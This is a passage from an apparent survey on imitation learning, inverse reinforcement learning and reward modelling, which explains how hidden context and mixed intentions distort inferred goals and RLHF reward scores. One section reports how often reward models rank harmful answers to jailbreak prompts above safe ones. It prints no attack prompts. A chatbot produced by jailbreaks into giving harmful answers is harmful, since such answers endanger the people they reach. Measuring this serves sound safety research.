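intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and do(a) marks an action the imitator itself chose. The second update omits P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken that action.

This term can outweigh clear evidence of a mistake. In another of Ortega and colleagues' examples, one of five slot-machine arms pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. If the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, conditioning gives a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 to arm 3 being best, against 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for each other arm. The probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33% after a loss. With intervention, it correctly falls to about 8%. Under conditioning, each further loss on arm 3 again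 doubles its odds against each other arm.

In one simulated run with conditioning, the imitator pulled the wrong arm 18 times in a row and won 5 of its 20 pulls. In all three runs that Ortega and colleagues show with intervention, the imitator was mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

Similarly, in the motorway example of Kumor and colleagues, a learner that picked its lane by guessing then treats the lane as a clue to its exit. A car at the T-junction might also turn left by chance and then give too little weight to a sign showing that its destination is on the right.

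Yet intervention alone would bring back the dithering. If nothing new appears during the ten ambiguous steps, the probability that the destination is on the left stays at 60%, and choices sampled anew at each step conflict again. The car's past actions show which manoeuvre it has begun, but not where its passenger wants to go. An engineer can keep the manoeuvre and the destination separate by having the car hold one sampled choice for a while and update its estimate of the destination only from outside evidence.

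### Language models and their own words

Ortega and colleagues apply the same argument to language models, whose actions are words. Writers often know things that their text doesn't state, so each word they choose is evidence of what they know. When a model generates a word and then predicts the next one, ordinary conditioning treats the model's own word as the same kind of evidence. If the model generates a guess at a person's birth year, it may then continue as if a well-informed writer had supplied the year.

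Their example is an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, and each time it agrees that the menu has tacos, then returns to cheeseburgers when asked again. To avoid this error, the model would have to treat the customer's words as observations and its own as interventions. Training a model on text it generated earlier makes the problem worse by confirming its existing biases.

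The effect is small when the conversation already contains nearly all the relevant information. Ortega and colleagues analyse models trained to predict recorded text, but don't measure how often the error occurs. Many chatbots are also trained on their own answers, which should reduce the error if the feedback comes from someone who knows the facts.

### When an expert has to respond

To teach an imitator to discount its own choices, Ortega and colleagues let it act and then ask the expert, who knows the hidden fact, what the right action would have been. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, but the episode continues from the imitator's own action. Training therefore includes many cases in which the imitator's earlier action was wrong, so the imitator learns not to rely on it.

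This closely resembles *DAgger*, the standard remedy for covariate shift. In ordinary covariate shift, DAgger becomes less necessary as the policy learns to predict the expert exactly, but when a fact is hidden, the bias remains no matter how much data the engineer collects.

The imitator can't learn the same lesson from recordings alone. If it turns left where the recorded driver turned right, the rest of the recording no longer applies. The engineer can't switch to a recording that begins with a left turn either, because that driver may have had a different destination. Even a dataset of every possible sequence wouldn't solve this problem unless the engineer added assumptions about the hidden fact.

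Swamy and colleagues work out when an expert's responses are enough. They study tasks in which a hidden fact is drawn at the start and stays fixed. Later observations must eventually reveal what the imitator needs to know, and early mistakes must be possible to correct. For DAgger, the average shortfall per step in a very long episode is then at most

ε × H

where ε is the remaining long-run error and H bounds the cost of recovering from one mistake. If ε falls to zero, early mistakes stop mattering. For behaviour cloning, the corresponding bound adds up the errors from every step, including the early ones, and Swamy and colleagues prove that in some tasks the loss really is of that order.

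They tested this on a five-armed problem like Ortega's, in which feedback after each pull is sometimes wrong. A learner trained by interaction matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Cloning matched the expert in some settings and failed in others, with sharp boundaries between them. When it failed, the cloned learner could repeat its first arm for 2,000 steps and be right only one time in five.

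Ortega's numbers may explain why the boundaries are sharp. Choosing an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best one by 6, because the expert prefers the best arm by that factor. A loss divides those odds by only 3, so the wrong belief grows even when the arm loses. If feedback were wrong only 10% of the time, a loss would divide the odds by 9, and the belief would shrink.

In a second experiment, a simulated running robot had to match a target speed. The expert knew the speed, but the learner was told only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Adding five steps of history made cloning worse. DAgger did not decline sharply, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with history than without. This doesn't contradict Agarwal and colleagues' results, because their robot's history included the block's starting position, which it needed to know.

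An expert's corrections help only if the policy observes enough to infer what they depend on. Zeng and colleagues collected three rounds of corrections for policies with two frames of history, but the robots still repeated alignment movements or stood idle. The corrections also contained hidden timing, which the policies could not infer from two frames. Similarly, an expert who knows the destination at the T-junction can't help unless the car eventually observes something that reveals it.

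### Learning from the environment instead

Experts are expensive to consult, so Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, look for a method that needs only recordings and access to the environment. They describe drivers who slow down because a forecast warned of ice that the car's sensors can't detect. A self-driving car that imitates them may treat its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice.

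Their method first has a policy explore the environment without being given the hidden fact. Because the policy's actions don't depend on the fact, a second network can learn to infer it only from what happens after each action, such as how the car responds to braking. That network estimates the hidden fact in every expert recording, and the policy learns to copy the expert given the estimate. At deployment, the network updates its estimate during the drive.

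Vuorio and colleagues tested the method on three simulated control tasks. In one, a spacecraft had to land although the controls for its left and right engines might be swapped. Ordinary cloning with memory did much worse than an imitator that was given the hidden fact. The new method matched DAgger on two tasks and came close on the third, where a robot had to run to a hidden goal and could easily set off in the wrong direction. The team deliberately made the environments noisy to make the expert's actions the easier clue, so the results show that the remedy works but not how common the problem is.

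They also prove that recordings alone can be enough, under the strong condition that every action occurs infinitely often in every situation within each recording. Driving data are far from meeting this condition, since a driver usually passes a junction once and takes one exit. The method also assumes that the hidden fact stays the same throughout a drive, but a road may be icy on a bridge and dry a hundred metres later.

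## Inferring goals when intentions are mixed

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want instead of copying what they do. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

The same idea attracted people who want machines to act on human values. Steinhardt and Evans name the computer scientist Stuart Russell as its most prominent proponent for this purpose. They add that almost any record of human behaviour, from videos to history books, could in principle serve as data. But the method has to explain every action by what someone wanted, and its explanations can be badly wrong when people want different things.

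### What noise reveals about preferences

People don't always choose the option they value most. Most methods therefore assume that they are *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they choose each option with probability

P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(b))

where V(a) is the value of option a, including its later consequences, and the sum runs over all the options. The constant β sets how reliably people choose. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very large β they almost always take the best option. With two options, only the difference d between their values matters:

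P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(-βd))

Occasional wrong choices show how strong a preference is. With β = 1, a driver who turns left 73% of the time values the left turn 1 unit above the right, and one who turns left 99.3% of the time values it 5 units above. If a driver always turned left, an observer could infer that she prefers the left turn but not by how much. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves a similar limit for people who are still learning a task. An observer who assumes only that the learners' average loss shrinks towards zero can generally infer only the preferred action in each state.

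The choices determine only the product βd, so engineers usually fix β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that this treats any departure from the best option as uniform random noise rather than a systematic habit.

To get from choices to a reward, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), use Bayes' rule. Each candidate reward R gets a probability

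P(R | recordings) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a_t | s_t, R)

where the product runs over all recorded actions a_t and the states s_t in which people took them. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, look instead for the single reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. They illustrate this with one path across a five-by-five grid, which reaches the goal by a shortest route and misses some puddles. The person may have missed them by luck, since many routes were equally short. The recorded path becomes more probable, however, if puddles are worth less than dry ground, so the method infers a dislike of puddles.

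### One reward for a hundred drivers

At the T-junction, suppose that β = 1 and that each driver values their own destination 5 units above the other one. The sixty drivers with a destination on the left then turn left with probability 0.993, and the other forty do so with probability 0.007. The expected share of left turns is

0.6 × 0.993 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.599

An engineer who fits one reward to all the drivers needs a difference d that gives the same share:

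d = log(0.599 / 0.401) = 0.40

On this evidence, drivers hardly care which way they go. In fact every one of them has a preference more than twelve times as strong. If the engineer instead keeps the difference at 5 and estimates β, the answer is 0.08, and the drivers appear to know what they want but to choose very carelessly. Either way, the intention of the forty drivers who turned right has become noise in the choices of people who supposedly wanted to turn left. (The same thing can happen when people who disagree compare two options and a model learns one score from all of them.)

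The engineer cannot detect the problem from the data, because the pooled reward predicts the share of left turns exactly. Its predictions fail when conditions change. Suppose roadworks make the left turn 1 unit worse for everyone. The pooled difference falls from 0.40 to -0.60, so the model predicts that left turns will drop from 59.9% to 35%. Real drivers care far more about their destinations than about the roadworks, so their share of left turns drops only to 59.0%. Rewards were attractive because they should carry over to new conditions, but the pooled reward does not.

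### Watching the same driver again

A better model has two intentions. A driver prefers left by 5 units with probability 0.6, and right by 5 units with probability 0.4. For a single choice, this model also gives a left turn a probability of 0.599. Any dataset with one choice per driver is therefore equally probable under both models, so adding more drivers would not help distinguish them.

Repeated choices by one driver do help, provided that the driver keeps the same preference. The table compares the probabilities of several records.

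| One driver's record | One pooled reward | Two intentions |
|---|---|---|
| One left turn | 0.599 | 0.599 |
| Ten left turns | 0.006 | 0.56 |
| Ten right turns | 0.0001 | 0.37 |
| Five of each, in a given order | 0.0008 | 0.00000000001 |

Ten left turns are about 95 times as probable under the two-intention model as under indifference. An indifferent driver will eventually produce a mix of left and right turns, which counts heavily against the two-intention model, so the test can support either model.

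With many drivers, two choices each are enough to reject the pooled reward. The pooled reward predicts that 48% of drivers will turn once each way, while the two-intention model predicts 1.3%. But two choices per driver yield only two independent frequencies, and the two-intention model has three unknowns, which are the size of the first group and the strength of preference in each group. Estimating them requires at least three choices per driver.

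The engineer also has to know which choices share a goal. A driver who goes home on some days and to work on others has no fixed preference between left and right, so her ten turns can look like noise. The engineer should group her turns by trip, because the driver's destination stays the same until she arrives.

When people can provide only a few demonstrations, data from related tasks can partly make up for the shortage. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a reward network on many related tasks so that a few small adjustments are enough to fit it to a new one. In the junction example, repeated recordings of individual drivers in other towns could show that people usually have strong preferences about where they go. That would support the explanation that drivers at this junction have two different intentions,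 which the local data alone could not do.

### Sorting the demonstrations

Real recordings don't come with a list of intentions. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use *expectation-maximisation* (EM) to find the groups and their rewards together. The engineer chooses a number of groups K and starts with a random reward for each. EM then alternates between two steps.

The first step calculates how probable it is that demonstration i belongs to group j:

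z_ij = ρ_j Π π_j(a|s) / Σ_k ρ_k Π π_k(a|s)

Here ρ_j is the estimated share of demonstrations in group j, π_j is the Boltzmann-rational policy for that group's reward, and each product runs over the actions in the demonstration. The second step sets each ρ_j to the average of z_ij over all demonstrations and refits each group's reward, weighting demonstration i by z_ij.

Suppose EM starts in the T-junction example with two equal groups, one preferring left by 0.5 and the other preferring right by 0.5. A record of ten left turns is 148 times as probable under the first group's reward as under the second's, so the first step assigns that driver to the first group with probability 99.3%. EM separates the two groups almost at once, and after a few rounds the estimated reward differences should be close to the true value of 5.

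With only one turn per driver, EM fails to separate the two groups. A left turn is only 1.65 times as probable under the first reward as under the second, so EM assigns a driver who turns left 62% to the first group and 38% to the second. The next fit gives one group that prefers left by 0.91 and another that prefers right by 0.09. EM stops there because this mixture already predicts 60% left turns. A different starting point would have led to another pair of rewards that fit equally well.

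Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested EM on twelve paths across a grid with puddles. Five came from a simulated expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. They allowed five groups, and EM produced two distinct policies and three copies of them. It also divided ambiguous paths between groups. For example, one path from the expert who ignored puddles happened to avoid them, and after the first round EM gave it a 30% chance of coming from the other expert.

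In a second test, a person drove a simulated car on a motorway in four styles, such as avoiding collisions but being willing to drive on the verge, or hitting all the other cars. The system then had to continue driving in the style shown in a new recording. Sorting the earlier drives by intention worked much better than fitting one reward to all of them, and also better than learning from the new recording alone.

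This system chooses actions by averaging the groups' rewards, weighted by the probability that the current driver belongs to each group. Averaging rewards is much safer than averaging actions. Suppose a driver's own destination is worth 5 units and the other is worth 0. Before the system has observed the driver, a left turn is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 on average and a right turn 2, while hitting the wall is bad for every driver, so the car turns left. If the car can also stop and ask, which is worth 4 to every driver, asking is the best choice. After one recorded left turn by this driver, the average value of going left rises to 4.98, so the car no longer needs to ask.

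### Good fit, wrong rewards

EM can also settle on a poor answer when the data support a better one. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) tested it on a grid with strips of three kinds of ground, crossed by simulated agents that each preferred one kind. EM started either from random rewards or from rewards based on a simple clustering of the paths. The loss on new paths was almost the same, at 20.05 for random starts and 19.65 for clustering. But random starts gave larger errors in the inferred rewards (6.75 against 3.70) and in the grouping (0.13 against 0.03). Accurate predictions of where agents go are therefore weak evidence that the inferred goals are right.

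Snoswell and colleagues then applied the method to GPS recordings of taxis in Porto, on a map with 292,604 road segments. A preliminary analysis suggested about three groups of drivers. Between 85% and 90% of the drivers appeared to prefer roads with higher speed limits, and the rest differed in the districts and types of road they favoured. The result is hard to check because nobody knows what the drivers wanted. Snoswell and colleagues mention that passengers may ask for the cheapest or fastest route, in which case some of the preferences are the passengers'.

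### Choosing the number of groups

In the puddle test, extra groups became harmless copies, but in general choosing the wrong number of groups, K, makes the results worse. Some rewards have to cover several intentions if K is too small, as the pooled reward does, and one intention may be split into several if K is too large.

Some methods estimate K from the data. Choi and Kim did so in 2012 with a *Dirichlet process*, a model that always leaves room for one more group. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine this idea with neural networks for the rewards. When their method considers one of M demonstrations, it has already assigned the others. Before looking at the actions, it gives the two possibilities these probabilities:

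existing group k: M_k / (M - 1 + α)

new group: α / (M - 1 + α)

M_k is the number of other demonstrations in group k, and a larger α makes new groups more likely. Suppose 60 drivers are in the left group and 40 in the right, α is 1, and the next driver has turned five times each way. Before considering these turns, the probability that the driver belongs to a new group is 1 in 101. But the turns have a probability of about 1 in 77 billion under either existing reward, and about 1 in 1,000 under a reward that values both directions equally. A new group for indifferent drivers is therefore much more probable than either existing group.

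Such methods require a lot of computation when states and actions are continuous, as they are for robots. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) similarly argues that most work on multiple intentions, including an earlier study that used EM to sort students by how they worked, can handle only a limited set of discrete states.

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) avoids the problem by sorting demonstrations without using rewards. A network first learns to place similar movements close together, then a clustering method finds the groups without being given K, and finally the system fits a reward to each group. The paper compares this method with a successor to InfoGAIL that needs K in advance and labels for a small part of the data. On a simulated one-legged robot with three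 behaviours, the older method scored 1 (perfect agreement) when K was set to 3, but 0.58 when K was 6 and 0.42 when K was 12. The new method scored 1 without being given K.

On a simulated arm that had to reach six kinds of target, however, the new method found twelve groups, two for each target: one with the elbow bent up and one with it bent down. Mone and colleagues present this as an advantage because an engineer can then choose the elbow position. The split also shows that a cluster of behaviour need not correspond to a distinct goal. The true reward depended only on how close the fingertip was to the target, but the reward inferred from a single group also penalised the other elbow position. Its distance from the true reward was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the higher of the two rewards for each target reduced the distance to 0.54, but this requires knowing which two groups share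 a target.

### Goals that change along the way

All these methods assign each demonstration one intention from start to finish. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) lets the intention change at every step. An earlier method assumed that the next intention depends only on the current one, which leaves out causes that build up slowly, such as tiredness. The 2026 model instead estimates the probability of each intention with a recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier steps, and uses EM to fit a reward to each intention.

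In a small test by Sheng and colleagues, a simulated agent headed for a goal, but each barrier it met made it more likely to give up and turn back. The new method predicted the agent's actions best, but it recovered only one of the two rewards more accurately than a method with one fixed reward. Its error was smaller for giving up, 5.60 against 6.74, and slightly larger for the original goal, 2.40 against 2.06. A single reward can evidently describe the main goal quite well but miss the other.

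The team also used recordings of ten thirsty mice in a dark maze with 127 locations. A model with three intentions fitted the data better than a model with one, raising the typical probability it gave each recorded move from about 42% to 52%. The reward for one intention led the mice to the water, another led them back to the entrance, and the third had no clear target, which Sheng and colleagues interpret as exploring. In recordings of people operating a robot arm, four intentions corresponded to approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments.

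There are two reasons for caution. First, the fit kept improving as the team added intentions, so they could not use it to decide how many to include. For the robot arm, they chose four because the segments became too short to name with five or more. Second, in the maze, the network that estimates the current intention receives the current action as input. At the T-junction, it could label a left turn as an intention to turn left, and the model would then give that turn a 99.3% probability, even if the data contained only one choice per driver. Some of the improvement in the maze may come from this shortcut.

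The four robot intentions are also stages of one job. An operator grasps a cup to carry it, so a reward for grasping describes her immediate action but omits her goal.

### Procrastinators, students and smokers

Steinhardt and Evans collect examples in which the method infers the wrong goals even from one person's behavior. In one, Alice has nine days to write a paper. The work lowers her total reward by 1 unit, finishing earns her a reward R, and finishing later earns slightly less. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all. Alice cares about the paper but leaves it until the ninth day.

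They gave Alice's choices to a model that assumes she is rational apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. After six days of waiting, the model assigned almost all the probability to R being less than 1, meaning that the paper wasn't worth the effort to her. When Alice finally did the work, the estimate of R rose again, but only to about where it had started. The model now attributed the whole sequence to noise, because without noise a rational person would never wait eight days and then work. With enough noise to make every day a coin toss, the sequence has a probability of 1 in 512. Alice's preference thus disappears in the same way as the drivers' did, even though all the choices come from one person.

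A second model also allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give much less weight to anything that isn't immediate. If tomorrow's work feels half as unpleasant as today's, Alice will put it off every day until no days are left. This model never assigned a high probability to her not caring. It succeeded because Steinhardt and Evans had included procrastination among the possible explanations, which an engineer can't do without first thinking of the right explanation.

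False beliefs cause similar errors. Suppose a man walks to a café and finds it closed. A model that assumes he knew the opening hours will wrongly infer that he wanted a walk.

Another problem is that most large datasets contain short snapshots of many people instead of long records of a few. Steinhardt and Evans compare this with opinion polls. A candidate's support can rise by 2 points because 2% of voters switched to her, or because 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. Similarly, people who act differently at one moment may have different plans or be at different stages of the same plan. Suppose 900 students each have nine days to write an essay, with deadlines spread evenly over the calendar. If they all behave like Alice, a snapshot of one day shows 100 of them working and 800 relaxing. A hundred students who work every day and 800 who never do would produce the same snapshot. The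 T-junction with one choice per driver is also a snapshot.

Long records can also mislead. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a dull task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys dull tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all 100 right, but if it gets two days wrong, it scores worse. A method that selects models by their predictions will then wrongly choose the first model, which predicts that the person will carry on with the dull task even if a shortcut to the goal appears.

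Details of how someone works, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam, may reveal the goal. Steinhardt and Evans take seriously the argument that the better model should therefore predict these details better, but they are not convinced. Linguists expected language models built on the grammatical structure of sentences to predict text better than models that treat it as a plain sequence of words, but they were wrong. Steinhardt and Evans suggest judging a model mainly on the predictions most closely tied to the goal, which here means those about day 100. This requires some idea of the goal beforehand.

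The last example is Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations, including untested ones. People who know about addiction would still doubt that he values it. More data about Bob's choices can't resolve this doubt, which makes his case harder than Alice's.

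### Learning a person's habits

If people depart from the best option in regular ways, a system can learn those regularities instead of treating them as noise. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, still assume that better behaviour is more probable, but apply this to whole policies. The usual model gives every action its own independent error, whereas theirs assumes that each person has one policy, possibly a flawed one, and that the same flaw affects all of that person's actions. The system updates its estimate of which policy someone is using as it observes them. This method predicted people about as well as imitation learning did, with far less data.

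Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, go further and drop the assumption that people are nearly rational. Their system has to work out which of several known goals a person is pursuing after seeing only the beginning of their route. It first learns a separate imitation policy π_g for each goal g, from demonstrations of people pursuing that goal. It then scores each goal by how closely the policy matches the T actions seen so far,

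score(g) = -(1/T) Σ ‖π_g(s_t) - a_t‖²

and picks the goal with the highest score.

Their example is a person who leaves home for either a shop to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the shop are equally short, but the person nearly always walks north first, through a park. If the person sets off east one day, a recogniser that assumes only that people take short routes can't distinguish the two goals, since walking east is a good start for both. Suppose the person starts east on one in twenty trips to the shop and on half of the trips to work. Walking east is then ten times as probable on a trip to work as on a trip to the shop.

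In a simulated version of this situation, Elhadad and colleagues showed their system, GRAIL, the first 20% to 40% of each route, and it identified the goal correctly every time. An older system that had learned the best route to each goal by trial and error did no better than guessing. When the team added pointless turns to the demonstrations and offered six possible goals, the simplest version of GRAIL, which uses behaviour cloning, scored 0.84 after 30% of the route, where 1 is perfect, and the older system scored 0.57. The older system assumes rational behaviour, and when the routes were perfectly efficient it scored 0.87 and the simplest version of GRAIL scored 0.79, although another version of GRAIL reached 0.92.

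GRAIL can still run into the averaging problem within a single goal, because its score compares each action with one predicted action. If a person takes the park route to the shop on half of all trips and another route on the rest, a policy that predicts the average will match neither, and the shop will get a poor score whichever way the person walks. Elhadad and colleagues tested only simulated agents, each with a consistent way of reaching its goal. The system also needs demonstrations already sorted by goal, and it can choose only among those goals, so if the person walks east to visit a friend, it will probably infer a trip to work.

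## Learning from judgements whose reasons are hidden

Chatbot developers also infer rewards, but from judgements: a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a network called a reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, and the chatbot then trains to produce answers with high scores. Most developers use the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

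P(a, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) - r(a)))

where r is the score. This is the Boltzmann-rational model for two options. Training minimises the cross-entropy of the recorded choices.

The reward model receives only the prompt and the answers, but people's choices also depend on other things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls these *hidden context*, which includes who judged, which criterion they applied and what they knew. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Most users then have a little less to read, but a few may never find out how they could afford college.

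### Winning on average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned score ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule from the 18th century. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another answer:

BC(a) = average of p(a, b) over all other answers b

where p(a, b) is the share of judgements that favour a over b. The proof relies on the slope of the loss, which is zero at the best fit. For each answer a, this gives

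Σ P(a, b) = Σ p(a, b)

with both sums over the other answers b. The scores must therefore predict the right total of wins for every answer. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answer with more actual wins gets the higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit, and 20% prefer B to A by 10 units. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 80% of the comparisons, and the learned scores differ by

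r(A) - r(B) = log(0.8 / 0.2) = log 4 = 1.39

The 10 units have no effect on this result. A developer could instead ask people to state how much each answer is worth to them, with 0 for the one they like less, and fit the scores by squared error. Each answer's fitted score is then its mean, which is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 for B, so B scores higher.

No method can reliably recover the average value of each option from people's choices alone. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half of the people and -1 to the rest. Half of the people will choose B, which is better than A on average by 1 unit. If the two values were 1 and -3, half would still choose B, but it would be worse than A on average by 1 unit.

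Ordinary carelessness does less damage. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random error to every answer, the Borda count and the mean usually produce the same ranking. The two rankings differ when hidden context affects some answers more than others, as with the grant.

With three or more answers, the Borda count can also overrule a majority. The table adapts a case from their proofs, with three groups of people and three answers.

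| Answer | Value to 60% | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Mean value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.25 |

P has the highest mean and beats each of the others with 60% of the votes, but Q gets the highest score because it beats R so often. Without R, P would score highest. The chatbot's behaviour can therefore depend on which poor answers the developer included in the comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

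### Votes, averages and reasons to lie

One defence of the Borda count is that it gives everyone equal influence. It is equivalent to replacing the value each person gives an answer with the answer's position in that person's ranking, then averaging the positions. This makes sense when nobody can compare the strength of two people's feelings, or when the disagreement is about taste, such as how long an answer should be. It also stops a small group with extreme preferences from deciding everything, which Siththaranjan and colleagues describe as a danger of using the mean.

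The mean is easier to defend when the stakes differ greatly and the developer can measure them on a common scale. Money for college is a fairly clear example.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. This is often true when there are many answers, because an answer that some people rank last loses many comparisons. It is false in the two-answer example, where A wins even though a fifth of the people strongly object to it.

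Annotators who care about the outcome may gain by misreporting under either rule. In the three-answer example, the 60% who like P best prefer Q to R. If they claim the opposite, Q's Borda count drops to 0.35 and P wins, which is worth 10 to them instead of 3. P would win even if only slightly more than 10% of all annotators lied. Under the mean, people can gain by exaggerating. If the 80% who prefer A by 1 unit say 3 instead, A's average rises to 2.4 and beats B. With only two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote, so nobody gains by lying.

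### Predicting a spread of scores

*Distributional preference learning* (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose as a partial remedy, predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. One version outputs a bell curve with centre μ and width σ, and another gives probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. With bell curves, the probability that people prefer a to b is

Φ([μ(a) - μ(b)] / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

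where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Choices can reveal the width because a mediocre answer and a divisive one have different records. A mediocre answer beats nearly all bad answers and loses to nearly all good ones, while a divisive answer may win about half the time against both.

The synthetic test used options numbered from 0 to 1. An option numbered a was worth a to everyone if a was below 0.8. From 0.8 upwards, it was worth 2a to half of the people and 0 to the rest, so its average value was still a. An ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count, which falls from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8. A system that maximised the model's score would choose an option just below 0.8, although the average value is highest at 1. DPL correctly predicted a wide spread of values for the options above 0.8.

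The larger test used conversations with a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic. People had picked the more helpful and honest answer for half of them, and the less harmful one for the other half. The prompts in the two halves were so different that a reward model could predict the criterion from the prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, which made the conflict stronger than in the original data.

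They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The jailbreak rate is how often a model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often a model agreed with people about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
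|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, bell curve | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, bell curve, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions rank each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted score distribution. A harmful but helpful answer may have a high average score, but it does well on one criterion and badly on the other, so its predicted scores vary widely and the lowest are very low. The improvement comes entirely from this caution, since both DPL models did worse than the ordinary one when they ranked answers by average score.

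DPL also gives a figure for a whole dataset, r², which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between answers. Hidden context accounts for the rest. In the version that uses bell curves, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture. In the version that uses ten scores, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 came from mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other, developers need a comparable dataset to interpret an r² value.

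### What a wide spread can show

A wide spread suggests that something outside the prompt and the answer affected people's choices, but it does not identify the cause. Different causes call for different responses. Caution about answers with a wide spread is sensible when an answer is helpful but dangerous, but it could also suppress information about the Pell Grant, since people disagree about that too.

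Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices can look the same even when the reasons behind them differ. If people split evenly between two answers, half of them may always prefer A and half always B, everyone may be choosing at random, or nobody may have a preference and the form may have forced them to pick. All three produce the same data, but a developer should personalise the answers in the first case, average out the noise in the second, and perhaps ask the user in the third.

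Asking the same person twice helps tell the cases apart, just as watching one driver at several junctions did. If the split is permanent, two different people disagree half the time, but each person gives the same answer both times. In the other two cases, one person's two answers differ as often as two people's do. Allowing people to answer "no preference" then separates those two cases. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on artificial data, and real people may repeat an answer because they remember it.

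The width also has no natural unit. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every μ and every σ leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. This doesn't affect r², because the factor cancels. They fix the scale by also asking whether each answer exceeds a low and a high standard of quality. If the standards are set at 0 and 1, and an answer passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, its μ and σ must both be about 1. In their experiments, other AI models supplied most of these extra labels. The labels improved the reward models but may have passed on the labelling models' own preferences.

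People often really disagree about which of two answers is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets of about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs of answers, with several people judging each pair. Their opinions diverged on 39% of the pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. In a sample of these pairs, differences over length played a part in 38% and 44% of cases respectively, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%. Treating all disagreement as noise would therefore discard a lot of genuine preference.

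DPL was not very good at finding these pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a method rates a pair that people disagreed on as more divisive than a pair they agreed on. Guessing would score 0.50, and the original bell-curve version of DPL scored 0.55 and 0.57 on the two datasets. It also predicted people's choices correctly only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 66% and 68% for an ordinary reward model. An improved version, which also learned from ties and from how strongly people preferred an answer, matched the ordinary model's accuracy and scored 0.62 and 0.58 at finding divisive pairs. So on real data, a wide spread is only weak evidence that people disagree.

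### Scoring answers for a particular person

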